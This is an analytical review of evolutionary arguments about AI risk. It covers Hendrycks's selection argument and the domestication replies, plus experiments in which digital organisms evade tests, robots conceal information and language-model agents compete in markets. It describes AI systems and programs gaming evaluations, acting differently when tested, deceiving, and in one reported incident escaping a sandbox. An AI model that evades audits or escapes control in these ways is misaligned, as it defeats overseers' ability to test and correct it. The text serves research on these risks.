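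Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, taught itself by playing millions of games and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Developers across the field also gave up transparency for performance. This supports the claim that competition can lead people to lose some of their control, but it doesn't show selection for selfishness, since AlphaZero is no more selfish than Deep Blue.

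Most of the premises are empirical, and most of those are forecasts.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AIs vary, resemble earlier AIs and spread at different rates | Empirical, and true now | A single AI with no rivals or successors |
| Competition, more than safety measures, will decide which AIs spread | Empirical forecast | Customers, courts or regulators driving unsafe AIs out of use |
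| Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour | Generalisation from biology | Selection that reliably produces unselfish behaviour |
| The things that sustain altruism among organisms won't protect people from AIs | Empirical forecast | AIs that continue to depend on people |
| Selfish AIs will be capable enough to cause a catastrophe | Empirical forecast | People keeping control of AIs more capable than themselves |

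The premise about altruism matters because many organisms do cooperate, mostly with relatives or with partners who can repay them. Hendrycks thinks people will stop being worthwhile partners once AIs outperform them at nearly everything. On this view, a group of AIs would gain no more from including people than a jury of adults would from including toddlers, even though a jury may judge better than a single expert.

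*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) agrees that mutual benefit alone does not explain why selection would favour AIs that help people. But in its model of interacting human and AI populations, selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour rather than pure selfishness, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either behaviour alone. The reasoning resembles that behind the 80-to-20 split described earlier.

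### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases an organism's or agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intentional. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers mate again sooner. Infanticide accounts for an estimated quarter of cub deaths.

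By definition, selection favours behaviour that increases propagation. If "selfish" meant only that, the premise would be true but harmless, because an assistant that spread by doing excellent work for millions of customers would count as selfish. The premise is alarming only if "selfish" also means harming others, which doesn't follow from the definition of selection. Selection favours harming people only in environments where doing so helps an agent spread.

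Others use "selfish" differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. For the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, an agent with some understanding of its own situation is selfish if its continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. The AI that helps build opaque successors could be selfish in the *Overview*'s sense without having any goals about itself. Evidence that AIs lack a survival drive therefore doesn't address much of Hendrycks's worry.

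Harm also does not depend on selfish goals. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI that automates a task and puts a person out of work without intending anything. The list-making agents in the arithmetic test had no goals about their own survival, yet they spread and made the answers worse. Predicting whether a trick like theirs will spread requires knowing whether it raises the fitness signal and whether copies inherit it, but not whether it is selfish.

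### Lions and spaniels

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that dangerous traits follow. Dogs meet the conditions too, since they vary in temperament, pass it on, and differ in how many puppies they have. But people kill dogs that attack them or keep those dogs from breeding, and many breeds are gentle and obedient as a result. Lions also meet the conditions, so we can't predict from the conditions alone whether AIs will resemble lions or spaniels.

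The best objection to Hendrycks's argument comes from Boudry and Friederich, who think it changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. At first the term covers any process that meets the conditions, including breeding, but by the end it means the blind process that shaped lions. Hendrycks sets this distinction aside in an appendix because it has little importance for biological theory. That is reasonable when asking whether a population will evolve, but the distinction matters for predicting what it will evolve into.

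To describe the differences more exactly, Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as Darwinian to different degrees. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck, and how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in fitness. Most animal populations are close to the paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. Empires are marginal because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing, and so are most computer viruses, because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

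AI development differs in several ways from the standard case of natural selection. Companies borrow from one another, so traits pass between lineages. Engineers sometimes replace a design completely instead of adjusting it, and they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people choose which versions survive. Even if all the variation were random, these human choices would send the population in a different direction from blind selection.

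These differences from biological evolution weaken the comparison with lions, but selection on a score is just as strong and can still be good at producing agents that game their tests. Some of the differences may even make gaming more likely. Companies can copy a trick that works for a rival without waiting for descendants to inherit it, and deliberate rewriting can find exploits sooner than random mutation, as in the audit example.

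Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. AIs are fully domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

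They do not equate domesticated with safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AIs to be lethal while keeping full control of their reproduction. They also accept Hendrycks's conclusion if AIs "go feral", meaning that the AIs copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. In a later Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry repeats that this could gravely endanger human societies.

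Boudry and Friederich add that even feral AIs might not evolve blindly, since intelligent systems could plan their own successors. But planning would not end selection. In Harris's model, AIs design their successors, and deception still spreads if it gets their descendants more computing power.

### When competition makes things safer

People might fully control how AIs reproduce and still get a result that none of them wanted. If a thousand companies each cut a few safety checks to keep up with the others, the market selects for AIs that do well without those checks. Critics therefore need to answer Hendrycks's premise about competition separately.

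Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where safety has improved greatly alongside fierce competition. Passengers care about crashes, so airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although early critics had predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards. Regulation contributed to the improvements in both industries.

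Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor. A reactor can fail in a few well-understood ways, such as loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in countless ways. The AI's engineers also don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference would favour selfishness. They think AI developers are returning to the position of breeders before modern genetics, who got what they wanted by trial and error.

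The aviation example works because the fitness signal tracked safety closely. Passengers can't inspect an engine, but crashes are obvious, so airlines competed on something close to real safety. A confident false answer from an AI can look exactly like a true one, and customers who can't tell them apart may keep paying for false answers. AI companies may therefore be competing on how good an answer looks, in which case stronger competition would favour gaming.

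### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the argument in PNAS. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They warn that it could bring about a major transition in evolution, which is biologists' term for a very large change in how life is organised. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

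The danger they describe in the ecosystem setting doesn't require great intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its account of the work, notes that the rabies virus is simple yet manipulates the mammals it infects. AI systems also share resources with people, so a program that copied itself efficiently would eventually take resources that people need to survive.

Their point about the breeder setting is more useful for understanding gaming, because the domestication reply should be strongest there. Farmers bred animals for traits such as coat colour and milk, which don't affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction. But AI developers are likely to select for cognitive capacity, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people or escaping their control.

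This claim concerns correlated traits. The inherited covariance between milk yield and controllability is presumably close to zero. If the covariance between cognitive capacity and controllability is negative, selecting for capacity will make AIs harder to control, even though no developer wants that.

Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for cognitive capacity for decades, and that the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that capacity always erodes control. But Boudry and Friederich describe chess programs as lacking situational awareness, an understanding of what one is and how one's actions affect the world. A system needs some of this awareness to recognise a test and change its behaviour in response, so chess programs are weak evidence about the covariance in systems that can.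 Boudry and Friederich also report a widespread expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems with situational awareness.

Müller and colleagues also object that a developer is only the first of many selectors. A company may select for docility, then a platform for engagement or for getting past filters, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers, as with open models, that these selectors are still breeders, and compares them to tobacco companies that made cigarettes addictive. Having many breeders should even make AIs less likely to all converge on one selfish type, since dog breeders have produced many different kinds of dog.

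The point about diversity is a good one for temperament but less reassuring about gaming, because breeders with different aims can share a weakness. A teacher, a lawyer and a programmer want different things from an AI, but if they all tend to prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, they will all select for confidence.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed these objections into a letter to PNAS, arguing that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close the world is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. In a reply published on July 2, 2026, Müller and colleagues answered that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, and that this ability could allow a move to the ecosystem setting even though evolution didn't produce it.

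They also stand by their warning that judging AIs by outward behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures, and argue that such "phenotypic" evaluation is inevitable as systems become more complex. Suppose an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has less than a 10 percent chance of revealing the failure, but if the agent then handles a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times daily.

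Judging by behaviour carries another risk, which Müller and colleagues don't separate from this one. An agent may behave well on the test because of the test. More testing helps to find failures that occur at random, but it helps much less with an agent that behaves differently when tested or one whose bad answers look good to the tester. Selection on the test can make both kinds of agent more common.

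In his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that evaluation will probably be phenotypic and that this "is not without risk", but points out that nearly all breeding used to work this way. Dog breeders knew nothing about the underlying genetics. That is true, though Boudry and Friederich also mention that domesticated potatoes often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Breeders could throw away a bad potato variety and plant another, but a hidden fault in an AI is harder to deal with if it is discovered after millions of people have come to rely on the system.

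The two sides also disagree about what to do while the facts are uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm that giving up a technology can do. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But Boudry is willing to consider a narrower rule for risks that are catastrophic and irreversible.

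Precaution may justify acting early, but it isn't evidence that dangerous selection is under way. The expert agreement that Müller and colleagues cite isn't evidence of this either. They find it alarming that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but their argument about breeding draws on his paper, so the two opinions are not independent.

A deeper disagreement concerns deception. Boudry accepts that a moth with false markings deceives its predators without knowing it, because the genes for the markings become more common when the deception works. Boudry thinks a deployed language model is different, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

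Boudry's own test leads to a different conclusion when applied to models in training. When false claims to have double-checked work become more common because they fooled the graders, the feedback is the same kind as in the moth's case. Even after deployment, companies decide which models to keep and how to train the next ones partly based on how users respond.

Boudry also maintains that AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything. A reader commenting on the essay cites an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents can evidently take harmful steps that their developers never wanted while carrying out a task, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are passive. One incident can't show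 whether selection produced this tendency.

If AIs did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry notes one exception, the many large animals that early humans drove to extinction. Humans were far more intelligent than those animals, and Hendrycks fears a similar gap between AIs and us. Boudry answers that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated AIs on our side. His answer is plausible if the domesticated AIs are reliable and at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

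By this stage, the participants all accepted that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions and that self-copying AIs evolving without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry even supported a ban on releasing them. The remaining factual disagreements were about how close such AIs are, whether greater capability makes AIs harder to control, and whether developers notice bad traits in time to select against them. Rana and Singh, in another letter that month, complained that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems lacked measurable thresholds. Without them, the dispute over how close the danger is can make little progress.

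Analogies with animals show that selection can produce both docility, as in the spaniel, and manipulation without any intention, as in the liver fluke. They don't settle which outcome to expect from AI, and a developer who wants to know has to find out what the selectors of AI reward.

### When the breeder can be fooled

Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that works out how people select AIs and hides its selfish aims to survive selection. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. They know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without an effective response from developers, as a Darwinian explanation would require.

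The charge of circularity is fair against an argument that assumes scheming AIs, but gaming can begin without them, and Harris's programs have no selfish aims. The audit example also suggests why a developer's response might fail, since the audit itself favoured evasion.

Boudry's evidence that domestication is working has the same weakness. Models score better and better on alignment tests, and developers retrain those that appear to deceive. Both facts are encouraging if the tests measure honesty, but models that had only become better at passing the tests would produce the same scores.

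The two camps partly agree about what a breeder who can be gamed would produce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich and dismisses the fear that AIs will want to enslave or exterminate people. It argues that because people select AI for usefulness, the result is submissive and sycophantic AI, which flatters users and agrees with them. The danger, it says, is that a chatbot will confirm an unwell person's delusions. Hendrycks also predicts sycophancy, as a case of appearing useful. The camps disagree about whether selection on appearances produces only flattery or also favours AIs that take control from people.

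Boudry grants that AI may manipulate people as addictive products do, and counts this among familiar worries, including reward hacking, but attributes the purposes behind such harm to people with bad intentions. That explanation fits a company that wants its users hooked, but not the people who wrote the faulty marking program, who wanted correct answers and bred agents that listed numbers.

Suppose a breeder has 100 agents. Eighty always obey, ten disobey openly, and ten obey only when someone is watching. The breeder removes the ten open offenders, and observed disobedience drops from 10 percent to zero. This is an improvement, because the share of unreliable agents has fallen from 20 percent to 11. But the test can't reduce that share further, since all the remaining agents pass it. If cutting corners unobserved gives the hidden offenders 5 percent more copies per generation, they will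 make up half the population after about 43 generations, while measured obedience stays at 100 percent.

Dog breeders seldom faced this problem, because a bite is easy to see and a dog doesn't know that its behaviour around people will decide whether it breeds. An AI breeder could stop the hidden offenders from spreading by catching just 5 percent of them in each generation, but only if inspections can tell them apart from the agents that always obey.

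## Experiments with self-copying programs and evolved robots

Since about 1990, researchers have run evolution inside computers, where they can watch selection happen instead of inferring it from animals. In one experiment, the population came to be filled with programs that behaved as the researcher wanted only while he was testing them.

### How digital evolution works

A digital-evolution experiment meets Lewontin's conditions by copying programs with occasional mistakes, usually in a limited space where new copies replace old ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two common designs. In one, which matches the breeder setting, the computer copies the programs that score best on a researcher's rule. In the other, which matches the ecosystem setting, the programs copy themselves and nobody scores them.

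The ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, an early ecosystem of this sort. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes starting it with a single handwritten program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. The program finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts their positions to get its length, and requests a free block of memory that size. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, starts the copy running, and repeats the process. The first copy takes 839 processor steps.

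Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Once about 375 programs have filled 80 percent of it, the system starts deleting them, roughly oldest first, though programs that cause errors go sooner. The system deliberately flips a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3 and 8 percent of the original program's offspring contain a copying error.

A program in Tierra can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run its neighbours' code. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer with its own machine language, partly because he worried that programs evolving on a real computer might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

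### Parasites and defences in Tierra

The first parasite can arise when one flipped bit in the original program turns the marker for the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The altered program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those instructions, so its offspring lack the copying routine.

A 45-instruction program can't reproduce alone because it lacks a routine it needs. This parasite searches up to a few hundred instructions into the surrounding memory, and if a neighbour has the routine, the parasite runs it there. Because the parasite is short, it needs fewer steps per copy than its host. Defences and new forms of exploitation followed over about a billion executed instructions.

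| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself and kept out the 45-instruction parasite |
| New parasite | 51 | Got round the resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copied itself and took over parasites' processors |
| Social program | 61 | Copied itself only when next to similar programs |
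| Cheater | 27 | Captured processors passing between social programs |

When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Programs that depended on one another could spread in this population, but cheaters then invaded them.

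Ray checked several of these steps by putting saved programs together in a fresh memory. The 45-instruction parasite soon died out among resistant hosts. With the ancestor, it coexisted in repeating cycles, because once parasites had made their hosts scarce, they could no longer find a copying routine. Of the fifteen 51-instruction parasites he tried against the resistant hosts, only one could persist.

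Tierra had no score and Ray wanted nothing in particular from the programs, so none of this was gaming. A later run came closer to gaming. The system gave each program processor time in proportion to the block of memory it held, so that long and short programs would compete on equal terms. This was fair only if the size of the block matched the length of the program. After 15 billion instructions, Ray examined a surviving program that was 36 instructions long but requested blocks of 72, which doubled its share of processor time. Its copying loop had also evolved to compensate for the larger block, which would otherwise have made the loop run for too long.

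### Organisms that stopped replicating during a test

Avida is another system of self-copying programs, which its users call organisms. The organisms can also perform small calculations on numbers they receive, and those that do run faster and therefore copy themselves faster.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, used it to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. He wanted to see how they became robust to harmful mutations, but they could also adapt by replicating faster, which would confuse the results. He therefore tried to block every mutation that raised the replication rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

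Replication rates in the main population stayed level for a while, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed as harmless and then replicated quickly once they were back in the main population.

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms performed the speed-raising calculations only some of the time, at random. An organism that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test, and if it survived, it could still benefit from the extra speed afterwards.

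A simplified model suggests why a test that caught half of these organisms wasn't enough. If the calculations, performed half the time, make a lineage grow 10 percent faster per generation, then by the audit inequality, catching just over 9 percent of offenders in every generation would stop them. But Ofria's system tested an organism only when it mutated. Exact copies of a mutant that passed weren't tested, and their faster growth would make up for the initial loss of half the mutants in about seven generations. Frequent mutation would trigger more tests and slow this recovery.

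The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage in the main population and delete, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms were now tested in the same environment they lived in. When the test was separate, selection favoured organisms that replicated slowly in the test and quickly in the main population. Any difference between the two environments that their code could respond to, or even luck, was enough to produce such organisms.

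This is deception only in the functional sense, since a short program cannot know that it is being tested. It is also the clearest experimental example of an audit selecting for evasion.

### Exploited simulators and scoring rules

Simulated bodies have exploited their scoring rules in more visible ways. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures, made of jointed blocks, that could walk. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed without walking. Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.

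Peter Krcah had to revise his scoring rule more than once when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times higher than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot swung high and counted as a jump.

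In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, giving programs a better score the less force they put on the plane and pilot. He expected this to take many generations, but solutions with almost perfect scores appeared nearly at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. The solution with the best score would have been disastrous on a real ship, which is the long-tailed kind of error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about.

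Fixing one flaw doesn't guarantee that the next solution will be valid. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Evolution first put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but evolution then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Sims, by contrast, patched the loopholes and eventually got creatures that moved in many interesting and physically realistic ways.

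People could recognise most of these failures once they looked at more than the score. For example, they could see that a pole was toppling rather than jumping. Ofria's problem was harder to detect because his organisms looked normal in the test. He noticed it only because he was also measuring replication in the main population.

Some traits spread without affecting the score. Computer programs bred in experiments tend to fill up with junk code that does nothing. If 90 percent of a program is junk, nine in ten single random changes leave its behaviour intact, so its offspring usually score as well as it did, while the offspring of leaner programs often score worse than their parents. In Harris's terms, junk raises the lineage exponent. It also slows later improvement, because most mutations no longer change the program's behaviour.

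Correlated traits can be just as hard to remove. In a system called Aevol, researchers evolved organisms that secreted a substance useful to their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some consistently kept them. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion usually damaged an essential gene too. A breeder could have the same difficulty removing gaming if the gaming depended on the same code as useful skills.

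### Robots that withheld information

Selection can favour concealment even when the score measures exactly what the researchers intend. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated groups of ten small robots in an arena with food and poison. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see.

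Each robot's genome contained 33 numbers that determined how it reacted to what it sensed, including when it switched on its light. These numbers were random at first. After each generation, the computer ranked all 1,000 robots by their individual scores, took the genomes of the best 200, recombined and mutated them, and placed the offspring in new groups at random. Mitri and colleagues ran this process for 500 generations in 20 independent populations.

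In a comparison experiment, the robots flashed at random, and their flashing could not evolve. Robots that found food stayed there, so their blue flashes still revealed its location, and the other robots evolved to drive towards blue light.

That put them at a disadvantage, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and robots sometimes pushed each other away. When Mitri and colleagues let the use of the light evolve, the information it carried about the food rose until generation 16 and then fell sharply. After about 50 generations, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison or elsewhere.

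But the signal never disappeared. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. The robots also remained slightly attracted to blue light. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback between signalling and response. When blue light is informative, rivals follow it, and a robot that lights up at the food loses a lot of fitness. As robots light up less near the food, blue light becomes less informative, rivals respond to it less, and lighting up reduces fitness less. Selection against the light therefore weakens until it only removes signallers as fast as mutation produces them.

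The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots responded more to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 20 populations. In a further test, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation and recombination rates to a hundredth of their former level halfway through. The share of time that robots lit up near the food fell from 12 to 8 percent, as the explanation predicts. The total information did not fall, because the robots had also become better at finding food, so more of them gathered there.

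Concealment depended on which robots competed with each other. Lehman and colleagues report that in related experiments, robots evolved to signal where the food was under conditions meant to favour altruism. Under other conditions, some lit up at the poison, misleading rivals that had evolved to treat blue light as a sign of food. The review *After 150 years of watching* (2022) concludes from this line of work that functionally deceptive behaviour may emerge even at low levels of complexity.

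In the main experiment, no robot gamed the score, since robots earned points only for time spent near the food. They withheld information because the computer ranked them individually and each robot's success came partly at the others' expense. A developer who ranked AI agents individually on a shared task could create the same pressure to keep useful discoveries private, even if the scores were accurate.

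### Programs that halt only when tested

Tierra and Avida begin with programs that can already copy themselves. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) began instead with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each. They divided the programs among 32 grids and gave each grid a polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n.

In each round, a program that comes up for an interaction must first calculate its polynomial for three whole numbers between 0 and 15, a step called validation. If it gets all three right, its probability of interacting with another program rises from 0.3 to as much as 1. In an interaction, the computer joins the two programs end to end and runs the result. The computer never copies a program itself, so a program spreads only if its own code writes a copy over its partner.

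Self-copying programs evolved reliably within a million rounds, but at first they made the population worse at mathematics. The earliest ones needed all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread they displaced programs that could solve the polynomials. Performance recovered when copiers evolved that needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for arithmetic.

In a control experiment, the system copied the programs exactly, without using any of their space. On average, more than 96 percent of runs then solved each quadratic task, compared with about 50 to 60 percent when programs had to copy themselves. For the cubic tasks, the figures were 21 to 31 percent with system copying and 4 to 7 percent with self-copying. When programs must copy themselves, selection rewards skill at both copying and the task, and the two compete for space in the program.

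Cicala and colleagues also charged programs for running time during validation. A program that passes interacts with probability

p = 1 − C(k/512),

where k is the average number of instructions it executes, 512 is the maximum, and C sets the size of the charge. At the standard setting of C = 0.3, a program that passes but never halts has a probability of 0.7, while one that halts after 26 instructions has 0.985. Under this charge, programs evolved to halt once they had their answer.

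In a minority of runs, some programs evolved to halt only during validation. During validation, the computer puts the test number in a storage slot called register D, and this number is nonzero fifteen times out of sixteen. During interactions, register D always starts at zero. These programs halt if the register contains anything but zero and otherwise keep running. Other lineages use the same cue to skip their copying code during validation, which saves 32 to 46 steps. Cutting validation from 72 steps to 26 raises a program's chance of interacting by just under 3 percent at the standard charge and by about 7 percent at the highest charge tested, C = 0.7.

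Conditional halting became more common as the charge increased, although the correlation over 800 runs was only 0.21. Like the programs that defeated Ofria's test, programs that halt conditionally detect that they are being validated and change their behaviour. But this is better described as an efficient division of labour than as gaming, because Cicala and colleagues rewarded correct answers in few steps, and the programs provide them. Copying during validation would be pointless, since the computer discards whatever the program writes outside its own 32 bytes.

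The verdict would change if the charge were meant to limit computer use in general. A program that halts only when it is being charged would then reduce its measured computer use without reducing the amount it uses in its interactions. Whether the same code counts as efficient or as gaming therefore depends on the purpose of the charge, so a program that detects a test is not necessarily cheating on it.

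Removing the cue might also be difficult. If the computer put a random number in register D during interactions, checking the register would no longer help. But the programs could still read the other half of the joint memory, which starts as zeros during validation and contains a partner during an interaction.

### Repeatable experiments and collected stories

Researchers can observe selection in these systems in ways they can't with lions or commercial AI products. Ray's software saved new types of program with their parents' names, so he could trace their ancestry and rerun an encounter with mutation switched off. Researchers can also repeat a run to see how much depends on chance. In Tierra runs that differed only in their random numbers, the shortest programs ended up with 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others.

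Good experiments also measure success separately from the score that drives selection. A program that gets one of the sixteen possible inputs wrong still passes Cicala and colleagues' three-number validation 81 percent of the time, so a population of nearly correct programs could look successful. The researchers therefore counted a polynomial as solved only if at least a tenth of the programs in its grid were right on all sixteen inputs.

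The evidence for gaming is less systematic. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The accounts are first-hand, but people had no reason to submit experiments that went as planned, so the collection cannot show how often gaming evolves. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many populations evolved to evade the Avida test or how long that took. Ordinary scientific papers have the opposite bias, because researchers usually fix an exploit and then report only the final experiment.

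Experiments with simple programs are good evidence that evading a test requires no understanding of it. The speed at which these programs learn to evade tests is a poor guide to how quickly AI agents would, because the programs find tricks only through random changes, which can be much slower than a language model's deliberate rewriting.

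## Experiments with competing language-model agents

Researchers have also had language-model agents compete with one another. Some experiments copy the successful agents and delete the rest. Others let an agent revise its own instructions after seeing how it did, or train a model's weights on the messages an audience preferred. In several of these experiments, the agents became less accurate or less honest. But only one of the five main studies included a neutral control, so it is harder to tell whether competition caused the change in the others.

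### A market whose agents don't know the rules

In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, agents answered arithmetic problems that are hard to solve without intermediate steps, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. All twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking switched off, so any intermediate steps had to appear in the reply. The original prompt told an agent only that it was an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number with a tool. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 a round for submitting an answer, right or wrong.

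One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer but let them write any amount at no charge. The other charged one unit per output token (a word or part of a word) but did not fine wrong answers. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The market then replaced it with a copy of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a model rewrote the copy's prompt. That model was given no more information about payments or bankruptcy than the agents were.

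In the first market, an agent that is right with probability p gains on average

100 − 500(1 − p) = 500p − 400

units a round, so it breaks even at 80 percent accuracy. The agents started at 37 percent. At that rate an agent loses 215 units a round and can expect to go bankrupt in about five. In the second market an agent that writes n tokens gains 100 − n, so it breaks even at 100 tokens. The agents started at an average of 309. An agent that writes this much has 164 units left after four rounds and goes bankrupt in the fifth.

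Each run lasted 25 rounds. The table gives averages over ten runs for each market and for a neutral control. The control had no money, and the program removed two agents at random each round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

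By the end, agents in the market that charged for tokens were wrong nine times in ten. Careful agents couldn't survive there. An agent that wrote 443 tokens, the final average in the accuracy market, would have gone bankrupt in its third round.

Even at the end, the average agent in the token market wrote 160 tokens and lost 60 units a round. Either the population had not finished adapting, or the rewriting kept adding wordy new agents.

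The inherited prompts show how the agents changed. In the token market, one late prompt contained the words "You are a silent calculator" and another contained "Silence is mandatory". In the accuracy market, late prompts contained instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. The same model wrote the prompts for both markets, with no information about which market they were for.

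### How much of the change was selection

Accuracy also rose in the neutral runs, from 38 to 67 percent, although nothing rewarded it. Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as a single data point, since the agents within a run are relatives, and corrected for making twelve comparisons. The correction raised the p-value from 0.039 to 0.117, so the rise is not statistically significant. But ten runs are few, and it would be a mistake to treat a rise of 29 percentage points as zero.

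If the rise in the neutral runs is real, about half of the 57-point improvement in the accuracy market may have come from the rewriting. Selection would then account for the 27-point gap between the final accuracy of 94 percent in that market and 67 percent in the neutral runs, which is significant (p = 0.041). Selection looks stronger in the token market when measured against the neutral runs, because accuracy there fell 27 points from where it started but ended 57 points below theirs. Selection therefore seems to have overcome a tendency of the rewrites to make agents more careful. Agents in the accuracy market wrote more by the end, but not significantly more than agents in the neutral runs, so selection may not have been responsible for the increase.

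The neutral control replaced two agents a round, close to the token market's average of 1.99 but well above the accuracy market's 0.74. Its prompts were therefore rewritten more often than those in the accuracy market. If each rewrite nudges an agent towards careful work, the control overstates how much of the accuracy market's improvement came from rewriting, and the 27-point estimate of selection's effect is too low.

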